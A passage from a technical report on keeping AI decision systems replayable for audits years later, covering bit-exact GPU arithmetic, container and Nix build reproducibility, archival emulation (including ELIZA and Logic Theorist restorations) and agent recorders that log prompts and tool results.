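Reproducing a GPU's arithmetic in software is too slow for large numbers of repeated runs. Comparing two versions of a claimant's file, with 1,500 runs of each, would take about 70 years on one M4 Pro. An auditor would do better to use the software method once, to check whether the log is genuine, and run the statistical comparison on whatever fast hardware is available.

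### What is still missing

The largest gap is attention. Attention includes matrix multiplications, but the kernel also rescales its running totals at every block boundary, which adds a rounding each time. With 10,000 earlier tokens, a kernel does this 79 times if it works in blocks of 128 and 157 times if it works in blocks of 64. Yang and colleagues set out what a descriptor for attention would need, including the block width, the rule that hides later tokens, the order of the sum inside each block, and the shorter number format to which the kernel converts the probabilities. They haven't built or tested one.

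Functions that work on one number at a time, such as exponentials, are less of a problem. Badash and colleagues point to an existing library that reproduces NVIDIA's versions of these on a CPU. Yang and colleagues leave sums across several GPUs to separate communication libraries, and Badash and colleagues list distributed systems as future work, so neither group can yet reproduce all the sums in a model spread over eight GPUs. None of the projects covers Google's or Huawei's AI processors.

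Badash and colleagues also leave putting their simulated multiplications into an existing model to future work. Until someone does, it's hard to say how much reproducing only part of the GPU's arithmetic would help. A replay with exact matrix multiplications and slightly different attention might match the logged text more often than a replay on a different GPU. But a last-bit difference early in the network can grow in later layers, and in BF16 it may be enough to change a token.

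### Probing while the hardware still works

Researchers have to run the tests while the GPUs still work, because they don't know in advance what they will need to test. When Khattak and Mikaitis relied only on tests designed beforehand, their models gave wrong results for FP16 inputs in 22.5% of random cases on the V100, 15.5% on the A100 and 13% on the H100. An older published description of the V100 was wrong in 55.4%. The researchers had not thought to test whether products stay unnormalized until they compared their models with real GPUs.

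After Khattak and Mikaitis fixed that, a GitHub user reported further mismatches, caused by a lower limit on the exponent that the tensor core uses for extremely small products. They could find the cause because they still had the GPUs and could design new tests for them. An engineer in 2050 with a faulty model and no GPU would have to guess. Khattak and Mikaitis say that an expert has to interpret each mismatch and that nobody has automated this step.

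The V100 came out in 2017 and was still available to them eight years later, at Durham University and Argonne National Laboratory. That is only about half the time between the refusal and the audit. The safest course is to probe each type of GPU soon after it enters service and keep the following:

- The tensor-core model as working code. Xie and colleagues needed only about 2,800 lines of Python for all the GPUs they covered.
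- The designed tests, with the exact inputs, the hardware's outputs and the reason for each test. Khattak and colleagues publish theirs for AMD, partly so that others can check the findings and extend the method to later GPUs.
- A large set of random inputs and outputs. For 16-product sums in FP16, 10 million cases take up about 720 megabytes.
- The table of descriptors for each library version, and the compiled kernels.
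- Reference outputs from the agency's own model, saved after each operation for a few test prompts.

The reference outputs are the only item that covers operations nobody has modeled yet. If an auditor's imitation matches the saved numbers up to the attention step in the third layer and then differs, the auditor knows where the fault lies and has correct inputs and outputs to test a repair against. In a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token in each, saving one set of BF16 values per layer takes 1.3 megabytes per token. Ten sets per layer for 1,000 tokens would take 13 gigabytes, a small addition to 200 gigabytes of weights. The tests should include long prompts and the batch sizes that occur in service, because prompt length and batch size determine which kernels run.

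Agencies could share most of this work. The tensor-core model, the tests and the descriptor tables apply to any system that used the same GPU and library version, so a public archive could keep one copy of each. Only the reference outputs and the kernels for unusual software are specific to one system.

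## Case reports: how containers and emulators have lasted

An exact software copy of a GPU's arithmetic will be useful in 2050 only if the rest of the software from 2035 still starts. Developers usually package such software in a container, but a container depends on the computer that runs it. The record of how long GPU programs keep working covers little more than a decade. Programmers have revived much older software, including AI programs from the 1950s and 1960s, but none of it needed a GPU, and the programmers still had to guess at some missing parts.

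### What a container holds and what it borrows

A container starts from an image, a stored snapshot of a file system. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) describes an image as holding everything an application needs: the program, its system libraries and its configuration files. For the benefits agent, that would include the inference engine, PyTorch and cuBLAS. The image consists of layers, each with its own hash, so an archivist can check that no file has changed.

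A container image doesn't include an operating-system kernel, the core program that manages memory and devices (unrelated to GPU kernels). The container shares the kernel of its host computer instead. Most images also work on only one type of processor.

A GPU program needs more from the host. According to NVIDIA's *Why CUDA Compatibility*, a program built with CUDA, the company's GPU software platform, needs a suitable GPU and a driver compatible with the CUDA version used to build it. A container can hold the part of the driver that is an ordinary library, but the other part runs inside the operating-system kernel, so the host has to supply it. In practice, the host usually supplies both. If an agency archives only the container image, anyone who wants to run it in 2050 will have to find a GPU, a driver and a kernel that work with the image and with each other.

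### How long an old CUDA program can run

NVIDIA promises that newer drivers can run programs built with older versions of CUDA. However, each driver supports only certain GPUs, and machine code for one generation of GPU generally won't run on a later one. The auditor can therefore either use an old GPU with the last driver that supports it, or use a new GPU and have its driver compile the program's PTX, if the program contains any.

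It is fairly easy to estimate how long NVIDIA will support a GPU. NVIDIA's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* explains that CUDA 13.0, released in 2025, can no longer build programs for the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations. Existing programs still run on these GPUs, but driver branch 580 is the last to support them, and NVIDIA will maintain it only until mid-2028. Maxwell dates from early 2014, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to drop CUDA support for Maxwell, Pascal, and Volta GPUs*, so it will have had about 14 years of driver support. Volta, the V100's generation, will have had about 11. On the same schedule, a GPU launched in 2034 would lose support between 2045 and 2048, shortly before the audit.

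The driver will still work after that date, but NVIDIA will no longer adapt it to new operating systems or fix its security flaws. The auditor will need an operating system from the same period and should keep the machine off the network.

Other libraries can drop a GPU before CUDA does. CUDA 12.8 could still build programs for Volta GPUs, but PyTorch removed Volta from its CUDA 12.8 packages because cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network operations, had dropped it (PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11*). PyTorch 2.12 stopped offering CUDA 12.8 packages altogether (PyTorch's *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)*). Volta owners could still get a legacy package based on CUDA 12.6. A V100, which is a Volta GPU, therefore needs a particular combination of software versions, and the archive should hold all of it because the download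 pages may not last.

New GPUs do not always run old programs. NVIDIA's RTX 50 graphics cards, released in 2025, came with a driver that ran only 64-bit CUDA programs. Many older games used 32-bit versions of PhysX, NVIDIA's software for simulating smoke, cloth and debris. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Don't Support 32-Bit CUDA And PhysX* reported that these games had to drop the effects or calculate them on the CPU, sometimes at fewer than 20 frames a second. The FPS Review quotes an NVIDIA staff member calling this "expected behavior", since CUDA 12.0 had ended support for building 32-bit programs.

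Later that year, NVIDIA restored the feature, but only for selected games (PC Gamer's *In a surprise change of heart, Nvidia's brought 32-bit PhysX support back*), including *Borderlands 2* and *Batman: Arkham City* (TweakTown's *NVIDIA restores 32-bit PhysX support for GeForce RTX 50 Series graphics cards*). These games are popular, and an old benefits system would have no comparable group of customers to complain if it stopped working.

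The games also kept running after the work failed to run on the GPU. If an archived inference engine did the same, the auditor would get a fluent answer computed with different arithmetic and might not notice. A replay should therefore record the device and GPU kernels it uses, and stop if they aren't the intended ones.

### Storing an image or storing a recipe

Developers often keep only the instructions for building a container image. In Docker, the most common container software, these instructions are in a short text file called a Dockerfile. A Dockerfile might start from a standard Python image, install a list of packages and copy in the application. Unless the list gives exact versions, Docker downloads whatever versions are current when the image is built, so the same Dockerfile can produce different software in 2035 and 2036.

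Malka and colleagues measured how quickly recipes stop working. They took 5,298 builds that had succeeded on the code-hosting site GitHub between July and October 2023 and repeated them less than two years later. Of these, 3,836, or 72%, still produced an image. The carefully written recipes in Docker's official collection did better, with 106 of 121 still working. If 28% of the remaining recipes failed every two years, about 9% would work after 15 years. Nobody has measured such a long period, and the failure rate may well change.

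Successfully rebuilt images seldom contained the same software as the originals. Of the 1,096 rebuilt images whose packages the researchers could compare with the originals, only 70 had the same version of every package, and half had changes in at least 22.6% of their packages. One changed library may be enough to alter the order in which an inference engine adds numbers.

Keeping the built image avoids these changes, but people routinely delete images from registries. The build logs gave the original addresses of 3,620 images, and 2,079 of those images were no longer available when the researchers looked. An agency should store its own copy rather than rely on a registry address.

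Even a rebuild on the same day can produce different files. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) tried to build images from 2,000 GitHub repositories that had a Dockerfile. Of these, 56% produced a working image, but only 2.7% of the working images were bit-for-bit identical when rebuilt. Changing the build settings raised that share to 21.3%. Leftover caches, logs and unspecified versions caused much of the remaining difference.

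Nix, a package manager (a program that installs software), uses much better recipes, which identify every source file and dependency by hash. In *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2024) tried to rebuild packages from a 2017 version of Nixpkgs, the Nix software collection. Of the 14,461 packages that had originally built successfully, they rebuilt 14,452, or 99.94%. Three of the nine failures came from build scripts that rejected the newer kernel or operating system, and another from an expired security certificate.

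A larger study, *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025), covered 709,816 package builds from 17 versions of the collection, dating from 2017 to 2023. In each version, at least 99.68% of packages could still be built. The share that were bit-for-bit identical to the originals was lower, rising from 69% to 91% over the period, apart from a drop in 2020. An update to pip, Python's package installer, caused most of that drop, leaving only 6% of Python packages identical. Of the mismatched packages examined, 15% contained the date of the build. A date inside a file is unlikely to affect a model's output, but an auditor can't tell from a mismatched hash whether the difference is a date or a reordered calculation.

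The Nix results depend on a storage service as well as good recipes. In both studies, the researchers took source files and prebuilt dependencies from the project's online cache, which had never deleted anything. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* mentions discussions about pruning that cache. Neither study tested how many packages could be rebuilt from the original download sites alone. An agency that uses Nix would have to keep a copy of everything its recipes refer to.

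For the Ten Years Reproducibility Challenge in 2020, the journal ReScience invited researchers to rerun the code behind papers they had published before 2010. The journal's stated aim was to reproduce the published results exactly on modern machines with as few changes as possible, and it warned that the first problem might be finding the code. Malka and colleagues report that participants generally succeeded but had significant difficulties. The participants were volunteers working on their own programs, so their success probably overstates what an outside auditor could do with someone else's system.

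Archiving both the image and the recipe makes sense. The image is the closest thing to the software that made the decision, but it is hard to inspect or modify. If a replacement GPU requires a small change to the inference engine, an engineer will need the recipe and all the source code to make that change.

### Emulate, convert or specify

Archivists have debated how to keep old digital documents usable since the 1990s, and the methods they proposed apply quite well to AI models. Jeff Rothenberg made the best-known case for emulation in *Avoiding Technological Quicksand*, a 1999 report for the Council on Library and Information Resources (CLIR). He argued that a file is meaningless without the program that reads it, and that only the program itself fully describes what it does. He therefore recommended that an archive keep the document, its original software and the operating system, along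 with a specification detailed enough for someone to write an emulator of the original computer.

Most institutions preferred migration, which means converting files to a new format whenever the old one becomes obsolete. Rothenberg objected that each conversion takes a lot of work and can lose information. He added that an archive can't postpone a conversion once the old software is about to disappear. He compared repeated migration to translating Homer into modern English by way of every language in between. He also rejected museums of working computers as a general solution, partly because chips decay even in careful storage.

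*Emulation & Virtualization as Preservation Strategies* (Rosenthal, 2015) reports that migration was still more common than emulation in practice, because emulators took more skill to set up than most scholars had and each item cost more to prepare. The two approaches have since come to be seen as less opposed. Dietrich, Kim and colleagues call the choice between them a false dichotomy, and Rosenthal points out that migration can be done by running the old software in an emulator. *An Overview of Emulation as a Preservation Method* (Kaltman, Schwaid-Lindner and colleagues, 2025) describes emulation as a growing practice in libraries and archives.

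The cost argument is weaker for AI decisions than for library collections. A library may have to configure thousands of different programs, each for a few readers, while one working copy of a given version of the benefits system would be enough to replay every decision made with that version.

Raymond Lorie of IBM proposed a different solution, the Universal Virtual Computer (UVC). The archive stores each file with a small program that can decode it, written for an imaginary computer simple enough for any future programmer to imitate. *UVC* (Lorie and van Diessen, 2005) specifies this computer in a few pages. The computer has 25 instructions and works only with whole numbers and strings of bits. Its registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, have no maximum length, so the specification needs no rules about overflow. The National Library of the Netherlands used an implementation of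 the UVC.

Rosenthal thinks the UVC was a distraction. Because only archivists wanted it, it got no help from the game enthusiasts and hardware companies that were already building emulators of real machines. He thinks the effort should have gone into making those emulators easier to use.

The table applies the three approaches to the benefits model.

| Approach | What the agency does | What the auditor can get | Main difficulty |
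|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | Keeps all the software unchanged and documents the computer | An exact replay, if the emulator matches the GPU bit for bit | NVIDIA doesn't publish all of the GPU's arithmetic |
| Migration | Loads the same weights into a new inference engine every few years | Repeated runs for a statistical comparison | Each engine can change the output |
| A small specified language | Writes out the model's calculations as a program for a simple virtual computer | An exact replay, if the program gives every rounding and the order of every sum | Very slow, and someone must write and test it while the original still runs |

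Rothenberg's case for emulation relied on the fact that manufacturers must specify their hardware precisely to build it. NVIDIA has such specifications too, but it keeps them private, so archives can't use them.

Migration is less risky for weights than for word-processor documents. An archivist can move the weights to another file format without changing a bit, then reverse the conversion to check. Errors are more likely in the tokenizer, the chat template and the engine's default settings. The archivist should convert from the original files each time, so that errors don't build up over successive conversions, and test every new version on saved prompts.

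A model may also be easier than a word processor to write in a small language, because its calculations consist of a few operations repeated billions of times. The UVC has no floating-point numbers, but a program can build them from whole numbers. Such a program would be slow, however. Suppose each multiplication and addition together took 100 UVC instructions and the emulator ran 100 million instructions a second. A model with 100 billion active weights would then need about 28 hours for each token, and a claim of 10,000 tokens would take more than 30 years on one processor. The auditor could still use the slow program to calculate a token or two and check a faster version against the result.

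Lorie and van Diessen recommend running the archived program on every file as it is archived and, where possible, comparing the results with those of the original software. The agency can't do this for every claim at such speeds, but it could test a few tokens from a varied sample of claims in 2035, while a mismatch would still be easy to investigate.

### What restorers had to guess

ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, is usually considered the first chatbot. In *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), Lane, Hay and colleagues describe how they got it running again from a printout found in Weizenbaum's papers in 2021. They typed in most of its roughly 2,600 lines by hand because scanning software couldn't read them reliably. The program needed an IBM 7094 and MIT's early time-sharing system, CTSS. Enthusiasts had already written an emulator for the computer and got CTSS working on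 it in the early 2000s.

Several functions were missing from the printout. The team couldn't find one of them, LETTER, in any manual. They worked out from the code that called it that it sorted characters into 14 categories, and wrote their own version. CTSS's ordinary loader couldn't handle so many files, so they compiled a larger one from surviving source code. ELIZA then started, but a single missing zero made it crash without answering. The team estimates that 96% of the code now running is original.

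The team could check their work because Weizenbaum had published a conversation with ELIZA in 1966. The restored program reproduced it except in two places, where this version lacked a feature that Weizenbaum's article describes. The team also found that typing a number could crash ELIZA, and they left that bug in. An auditor should also leave bugs in, since a repaired system might decide a claim differently from the one that refused it.

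The Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic, is even older. In *Executable Archaeology*, Moews and Shrager (2026) revived a 1963 version by running it on the emulated IBM 7094 and also by writing new interpreters for IPL-V, the program's language. IPL-V already described an abstract machine, so the second method tests something like Lorie's idea.

The IPL-V manual was incomplete. The program worked only if an instruction for copying lists returned an empty cell when it received a zero, which the manual didn't mention. Moews found the same behavior in the IPL-V system on the emulated computer, but that system lacked the instructions the program used to read lines of input. After repairs to the program itself, both methods gave nearly the same output as the one shown in a 1963 report. The remaining differences were mostly in counts of computing effort and in memory addresses.

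People had carried out the steps of a 1956 version of the Logic Theorist by hand but had never run it on a computer, so Moews had no machine output to compare with. Moews had to make up definitions for some undefined operations and rewrote parts of the program after it fell into an endless loop. The program now finds proofs, but nobody can say whether it behaves exactly as its creators intended.

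Saved output helped most in these cases, because the restorers could use it to tell when a guess was wrong. A similar approach could recover some parts of the benefits system. If the chat template were lost, an engineer could try likely versions and see which one made the logged answers most probable. Lost weights could not be recovered, because no one could work out billions of missing numbers from the surrounding code.

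Libraries and museums now offer some old software that readers can run without restoring it themselves. Rosenthal describes bwFLA, an "emulation as a service" system from the University of Freiburg. A reader clicks a link, and a remote server starts an emulated Macintosh with the *Chop Suey* CD-ROM already loaded. The archivist has already done the difficult work of assembling a disk image with the right operating system and recording which emulator to use and how to configure it. An auditor's office could work the same way, with one specialist team preparing each system for many auditors.

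Some industrial sites have avoided having to restore old systems by keeping them in continuous use. Operators of PDP-11 and VAX minicomputers, which Digital Equipment Corporation launched in the 1970s, kept them running with spare parts or moved the unchanged software to commercial emulators. They use the software every day, so they notice faults while someone still knows the system. An archived model could stop working without anyone noticing until an audit.

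### Emulating a whole GPU

The emulators that archives use can imitate a complete computer from the 1990s, but not a modern GPU. Rosenthal explains that in 2015 the widely used emulator QEMU could imitate a simple graphics card or a 1990s model. Games that expected a GPU were unusable with the simple card, but QEMU could also pass 3D graphics work to the host computer's GPU. The same method could let an old AI program start in 2050, but the new GPU would do the arithmetic, so the output bits could differ from the original's.

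Chip designers use detailed GPU simulators, such as the academic simulator Accel-Sim, to estimate how fast a proposed design would run. These simulators are extremely slow because they follow instructions and memory traffic through each clock cycle. At a slowdown of one million, the 200 seconds that the agent might have spent on a claim would become more than six years. Accel-Sim's main mode also couldn't produce the model's answer, because it works from a recording of the instructions that a real GPU carried out and predicts their timing without recalculating the numbers.

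An auditor doesn't need the timing, so an emulator that only calculated results could skip most of that work, much like the bit-exact models of tensor cores, which would take days per claim. It would still have to run every other instruction in the program and respond to the driver as a GPU would. NVIDIA publishes a specification for PTX but no full one for the machine code, and some closed libraries may contain only machine code for certain GPUs. An emulator that ran PTX would also miss any reordering by NVIDIA's compiler. An agency in 2035 would therefore do better to keep several of the original GPUs than to rely on a future emulator, at least in the early years.

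### Licences and missing libraries

An archive may have every file it needs but no legal right to run the software. Rothenberg noted that operating systems and drivers are often proprietary, and suggested negotiating free use of obsolete software or extending copyright exceptions to cover it. Sixteen years later, Rosenthal named the law as one of the two most important barriers to emulation, describing it as unclear in places and highly restrictive where it was clear. For example, Basilisk II is a free emulator of early Macintosh computers, but users have to supply Apple's operating system and a copy of a Macintosh's ROM.

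The benefits system would probably depend on closed software too, including the GPU driver, cuBLAS and cuDNN. The agency's contract should let it keep copies of these for audits and let a court or an outside expert run them, because the agency may have nobody to ask for permission if the supplier goes out of business.

Licence checks can also prevent software from running even when the agency is entitled to use it. Some commercial programs contact the vendor's server when they start, or stop working after a certain date. The server may have closed by 2050, so the agency should obtain a version that works offline. Setting the computer's clock to the date of the decision may get past an expired licence or certificate. If a chat template inserts the current date, this also makes it insert the right one.

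### What fifteen years requires

Besides the container image, the agency should archive a full copy of the host's disk, including the versions of the operating system, kernel, driver and container software that worked together. It also needs the installers, the source code and a few complete servers with the original type of GPU. Spare GPUs alone aren't enough, because a computer from 2050 may have no slot that fits them.

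Someone then has to start the system regularly. A restart test could use the archived files on a blank machine with no internet connection. If the system tries to download a missing file, the test will fail while the file is still easy to find. The tester runs a set of prompts saved in 2035 and compares the hashes of the outputs with the originals. On the original type of GPU with repeatable kernels, the hashes should match exactly. On a newer GPU, the tester can record how far the outputs differ, and a sudden change from the previous test would point to a fault.

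The tester should be someone who didn't build the archive and has only its written instructions. People who know a system tend to supply missing steps from memory, which may be why the IPL-V manual omits the empty cell.

NVIDIA releases a driver branch with long-term support about every 18 months and maintains each one for three years. A test every year or two would therefore catch most compatibility changes before the previous driver lost support. The agency could run each test when it copies the archive to new storage, which Rothenberg says any archive must do every few years. Between 2035 and 2050, it would run perhaps ten tests, each taking a few days of an engineer's time.

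The most important test is the last one before the original GPUs fail, because after that nobody can compare a new emulator or converted model with them. If a restart fails in 2038, the people who built the system will probably still be working and can identify what is missing. By 2050, many of them will have retired, and the auditor may have to work out what is missing from the surrounding code, as ELIZA's restorers did with LETTER.

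## Agent recorders: keeping the prompts, tools and data around the model

Even with the original weights and identical arithmetic, a replay can fail because the model reads different text. The difference is easy to overlook. The Llama 3.2 chat template, for example, inserts the date, and when the date changed during tests by Cooper and colleagues, outputs differed between GPUs and between seeds, which looked like a hardware problem. The change affected runs both with and without their remedy for rounding. They set the date to a fixed value for the tests they reported. The templates of the other two models had no date field, so an auditor has to check each template separately.

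In an audit, the wrong date could change the decision. Suppose the claimant was 52 in 2035. If the template inserts a date in 2050, the model may calculate an age of 67 from the date of birth and apply the rules for pensioners. The auditor can correct the date, because the log shows when the agency decided the claim. But nobody can reconstruct the earnings figure, the search results or the agent's notes afterwards, so the agency has to record them in 2035.

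### Recording and playing back a run

Developers have built several recorders for agents, often to find bugs. Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, describes one that works like this:

1. Before the agent's code calls the model, the recorder computes a hash of the whole request, including the system prompt, messages, model name and tool descriptions. For a tool call, it uses the tool's name and a hash of the arguments.
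2. The call goes ahead, and the recorder stores the response under that hash.
3. On replay, the agent's code runs again and builds its requests again, and the recorder hashes each one.
4. If the hash matches a stored one, the recorder returns the stored response without calling the model or tool.

In permissive mode, the recorder sends any request without a recorded match to the live model or tool and saves the response as part of a new run. In strict mode, it compares the new run with the record event by event and reports an error at the first difference. An auditor should normally use strict mode, because in 2050 a live request might reach a newer model at the same address.

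Strict mode also catches code that reads the clock or generates a random number directly. Nakajima's rules forbid this, but nothing enforces them during the original run, so only a strict replay reveals a violation. The agency should run one soon after it deploys the system, while the programmers can still fix the code.

A request's hash is not always enough to find the right response. If the agent looks up a record twice and the record changes in between, the two requests have the same hash but different responses. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) numbers the calls to each model or tool, so that during replay the third call gets the third recorded response. It stops if the number of calls changes, but it doesn't detect when calls to different tools swap places.

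A successful playback shows that the record is consistent, but it doesn't test the model. Nakajima's demonstration, which researches three companies for an investor, makes 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. It gives an identical log every time because every response comes from a stored file and no model runs. If someone had changed a stored "approve" to "refuse" and recomputed the later hashes, the playback would still succeed. Nakajima states that replay in this sense never means that running the agent is reproducible.

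Chawla and Koul measured how little a full playback can test. They built six small incidents, including one in which an agent refunded an amount based on the order number, and wrote a corrected tool for each. They then altered the corrected tools in 192 ways. Playing back every response caught none of the alterations, because the altered code never ran. When the tool ran live on the recorded arguments, the tests caught 51. Of the other 141, 110 made no difference to the recorded case, and 31 changed only details that the tests ignored. The models in these incidents were simulated, so the experiment supports the method but doesn't show how real models behave in a replay.

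### Running the model on recorded tool results

Chronicle lets the user choose which parts run live. An auditor testing the model would run the archived model and supply the recorded tool results.

Suppose that in 2035 the agent looked up the claimant's earnings for the previous year. The registry returned $24,000, which was too much to qualify, and the agent refused the claim. In 2037, the registry corrected the entry to $2,400. The auditor could set up the replay in four ways.

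| Setup | Earnings figure the model receives | What the auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Full playback | None, because the model doesn't run | How the agent's code handled the stored responses |
| Live model, live registry | $2,400, if the registry still exists | How the old model would decide on current data |
| Live model, recorded results | $24,000 | Whether the model would plausibly refuse on the evidence it had |
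| Live model, recorded results with the corrected entry | $2,400 | Whether the wrong entry changed the outcome |

Rerunning the model against the live registry can mislead an auditor. If the model approves the claim on current data, the auditor may suspect that someone forged the log, although the model and the log are both fine. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) also distinguishes a live rerun, where changed data can explain a changed decision, from a controlled replay with frozen tool responses.

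The auditor can test the corrected entry without rerunning the model from the beginning. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a method that supplies the recorded model and tool responses up to a chosen point, stopping if any request doesn't match the record, and then runs everything live. The auditor could replay the case up to the registry lookup, insert $2,400, and let the model continue live, but still answer later tool calls from the record. Rounding differences in the earlier rounds then couldn't change what the agent does before it reaches the lookup.

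If the model samples its tokens at random, one run is not enough to show whether a tool result affected the decision. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) replaces a tool result, runs the agent forward many times, and compares the outcomes with those of runs where nothing changed. If 180 of 200 runs end in refusal with the wrong entry of $24,000, and 50 of 200 do with $2,400, the wrong entry made refusal much more likely.

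Shah's method can also redraw one of the model's own decisions to see whether it mattered. However, redrawing an early step redraws all the later ones too, so an irrelevant early step can seem important. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a new draw still changes the outcome. In small artificial systems with a known cause, this found the right step. The demonstrations used imitation tools, and the method doesn't cover real tools with side effects. Still, reading the transcript is a poor alternative, since language models picked out the step that caused a failure only about 14% of the time on a benchmark Shah cites.

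### When the model requests something new

If the replay uses earnings of $2,400 instead of $24,000, the agent might request a specialist's report on the back injury. It never opened that report in 2035, when it had no reason to look further, so the recorder has no saved response to return.

This can also happen when the auditor changes nothing. In *DFAH-Bench* (2026), Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 synthetic finance cases. On average, 94% to 95% of runs gave the most common decision for their case, but only 45% to 52% followed the most common sequence of tool calls, including arguments and results. The lowest possible score with three runs per case is 33%, so the paths varied widely.

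These hosted models ran with their providers' default sampling, so an archived model run at temperature zero would probably vary less. Variation also depends on how freely the agent can choose its tools. When the task always required the same four lookups, two small local models repeated every call exactly in all the cases Khatchadourian could score.

In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on recorded responses from 993 online tools. When a request exactly matches a recorded one, their software returns the stored response. Otherwise, a language model can choose a stored response to a similar request, write a new one based on similar examples, or return an error.

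| How the software handled the request | Share of 124,765 calls |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 33.1% |
| Stored response to a similar request | 18.4% |
| Newly written response | 13.8% |
| Error | 34.7% |

About a fifth of the non-error responses were therefore made up. An auditor replaying the original model should see fewer unmatched requests, because the calls here came from a different model than the one that made the recordings. But some are hard to avoid. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of travel-planning agents, had the same problem because models wrote the same arguments in slightly different ways. It also fills the gaps with generated responses, but keeps them in a separate file from the real ones.

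A made-up response may be good enough for training, but in an audit, a made-up medical report could decide the claim. Even a stored response to a similar request is risky. In one of the *DFAH-Bench* cases, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for earlier fixes to a data error. Its search phrase returned nothing in one run, but a slightly different phrase in the other two returned a record of 50 earlier cases that had all gone to a human. Software that treated the phrases as equivalent would have changed the evidence given to the model.

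A stricter rule would suit an audit better. The software could ignore differences that can't affect a tool, such as the order of named fields in a request. If there is still no match, it could search copies of the registry and the claimant's file as they stood in 2035. If that fails too, it should stop the run and mark it as unresolved. Returning an error to the agent would be worse, because the agent might refuse the claim for lack of evidence.

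The auditor then has to report the stopped runs. Suppose 60 of 200 runs stop and 100 of the remaining 140 end in refusal. The refusal rate among completed runs is 71%, but the rate for all 200 could be from 50% to 80%. The completed runs may not be typical, since an agent that looks for more medical evidence is probably more likely to approve the claim.

Some tools take actions as well as return information. If the agent sent a refusal letter through a tool, the replay must return the recorded confirmation without sending another letter.

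### What existing recorders have kept

Ordinary logs often lack what these methods need. Khatchadourian analyzed 2,957 recorded runs for *Replayable Financial Agents* and found several gaps:

- The logs didn't consistently keep the arguments and results of tool calls. For cases where the decision varied, the software had rewritten the logs with empty lists of tool results.
- When the software couldn't find a decision in the model's answer, it filled in a default such as "investigate". The logs didn't distinguish these defaults from the model's own decisions.
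- Logs for Anthropic's models gave the temperature as zero, but the requests had never set one.

Any of these could mislead the auditor. If the benefits software had recorded "refuse" whenever it failed to parse an answer, the auditor might spend weeks looking for the model's reasons. The remaining data also lacked the detail to explain some differences. One model made the same decision in every run on 84% of the data-error cases, but called its tools in the same order on only 26%. Without the arguments and results of the tool calls, nobody can tell whether the model saw different evidence when the order changed.

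Repeating a run doesn't reveal that its record is missing a tool call. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from the records of 48 runs, and the repeated runs still agreed perfectly because their records all lacked the same call. Checking for required tools caught 24 of the deletions. Comparing each record with a second one, made when the tool finished, caught all of them. Both records came from the same program, so a fault in that program could still have affected both. The benefits agency could make a similar comparison by having the registry keep its own list of lookups.

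How records are organized also matters. In the replay test from *Reliable Before Profitable*, replay succeeded only with organized records. The language model acting as auditor found all the requested evidence in those records, 43.2% in the unorganized ones, and 27.6% when it had only the final files. The test put unorganized records at a particular disadvantage because a full replay needed at least 16 separate items, the auditor could make only 12 calls, and only the organized version let it look up several items by type in one call.

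NovaFabric, an open-source recorder, is designed to produce evidence for outside auditors. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) reports that the recorder replayed ten test scenarios without calling a live model, but only two ran to completion. The others failed because the software didn't yet supply recorded tool responses. It had captured all the expected model calls, but only 65.2% of the kinds of evidence that the scenarios should have produced. Its digital signature reveals changes made after signing, but whoever holds the key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. This is a good reason for someone outside the agency to hold a copy of each record from the start.

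In a technical report from October 2026, also titled *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes a newer version that can supply some recorded tool responses, but has not repeated the evaluation with it. The software has a mode called "exact" that only checks whether the record lists the software environment and a seed for every model call, without running anything. The file format is still changing, and the validator in version 0.104 rejects records from version 0.105. An agency that uses such a recorder should archive the recorder's software with the records.

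### What recorders tend to miss

A recorder can store only what passes through it. Chawla and Koul warn that playback is unreliable when a tool depends on something outside its recorded input, such as a clock or a database. If a programmer forgets to connect a tool to the recorder, that tool runs live during the replay.

**Hidden additions to the prompt.** A template can add text to the prompt, such as the date in the Llama template. A recorder that stores messages before the template joins them will miss this text, so the agency should also store the final token sequence. If the agency rents a hosted model, only the provider can record that sequence.

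Lu and colleagues list search indexes among the sources whose results change over time. Stored results are enough for a replay if the model repeats its original search. If it searches for something else, the auditor needs the index and documents as they were at the time of the original search, along with any model that ranked the results.

**Memory summaries.** Agents often store summaries of earlier conversations, and Nakajima notes that many memory systems only partly record where these summaries came from. The archive needs the exact summary the agent read, because regenerating it could change the wording. It also needs the material it summarized, in case the summary left out an important fact.

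**Outside filters and classifiers.** In the banking part of *DFAH-Bench*, a second model had to approve each change to an account. The software blocked any request with more than 90,000 bytes of input before it reached that model, which stopped 481 of 1,780 proposed changes. The agent completed 121 of 270 tasks with simple format checks alone, but only 81 and 70 with the two approval models tested. An auditor who had only the agent's weights could not reproduce these outcomes and might not realize there was a size limit.

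**Other providers' models.** One of those approval models came from a different company than the agent's model. A benefits agency could likewise own the weights of its main model but rent the one that reads scanned medical forms. If the rented model becomes unavailable, the auditor can reuse its recorded answers but can't test how it would have read a corrected form.

### Storage and personal data

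Text takes up little space unless the recorder stores the same passages repeatedly. Chronicle needed at most 1.44 kilobytes per call, but its test cases were tiny. Suppose the benefits agent makes 30 model calls on a claim, each with 40,000 tokens of text. At about four bytes per token, storing every request in full takes 4.8 megabytes. Most of that text is the same in every request, so storing each passage once and referring to it by its hash would take closer to 160 kilobytes. For a million claims, this reduces the total from 4.8 terabytes to about 160 gigabytes, less than one copy of the weights in the earlier example.

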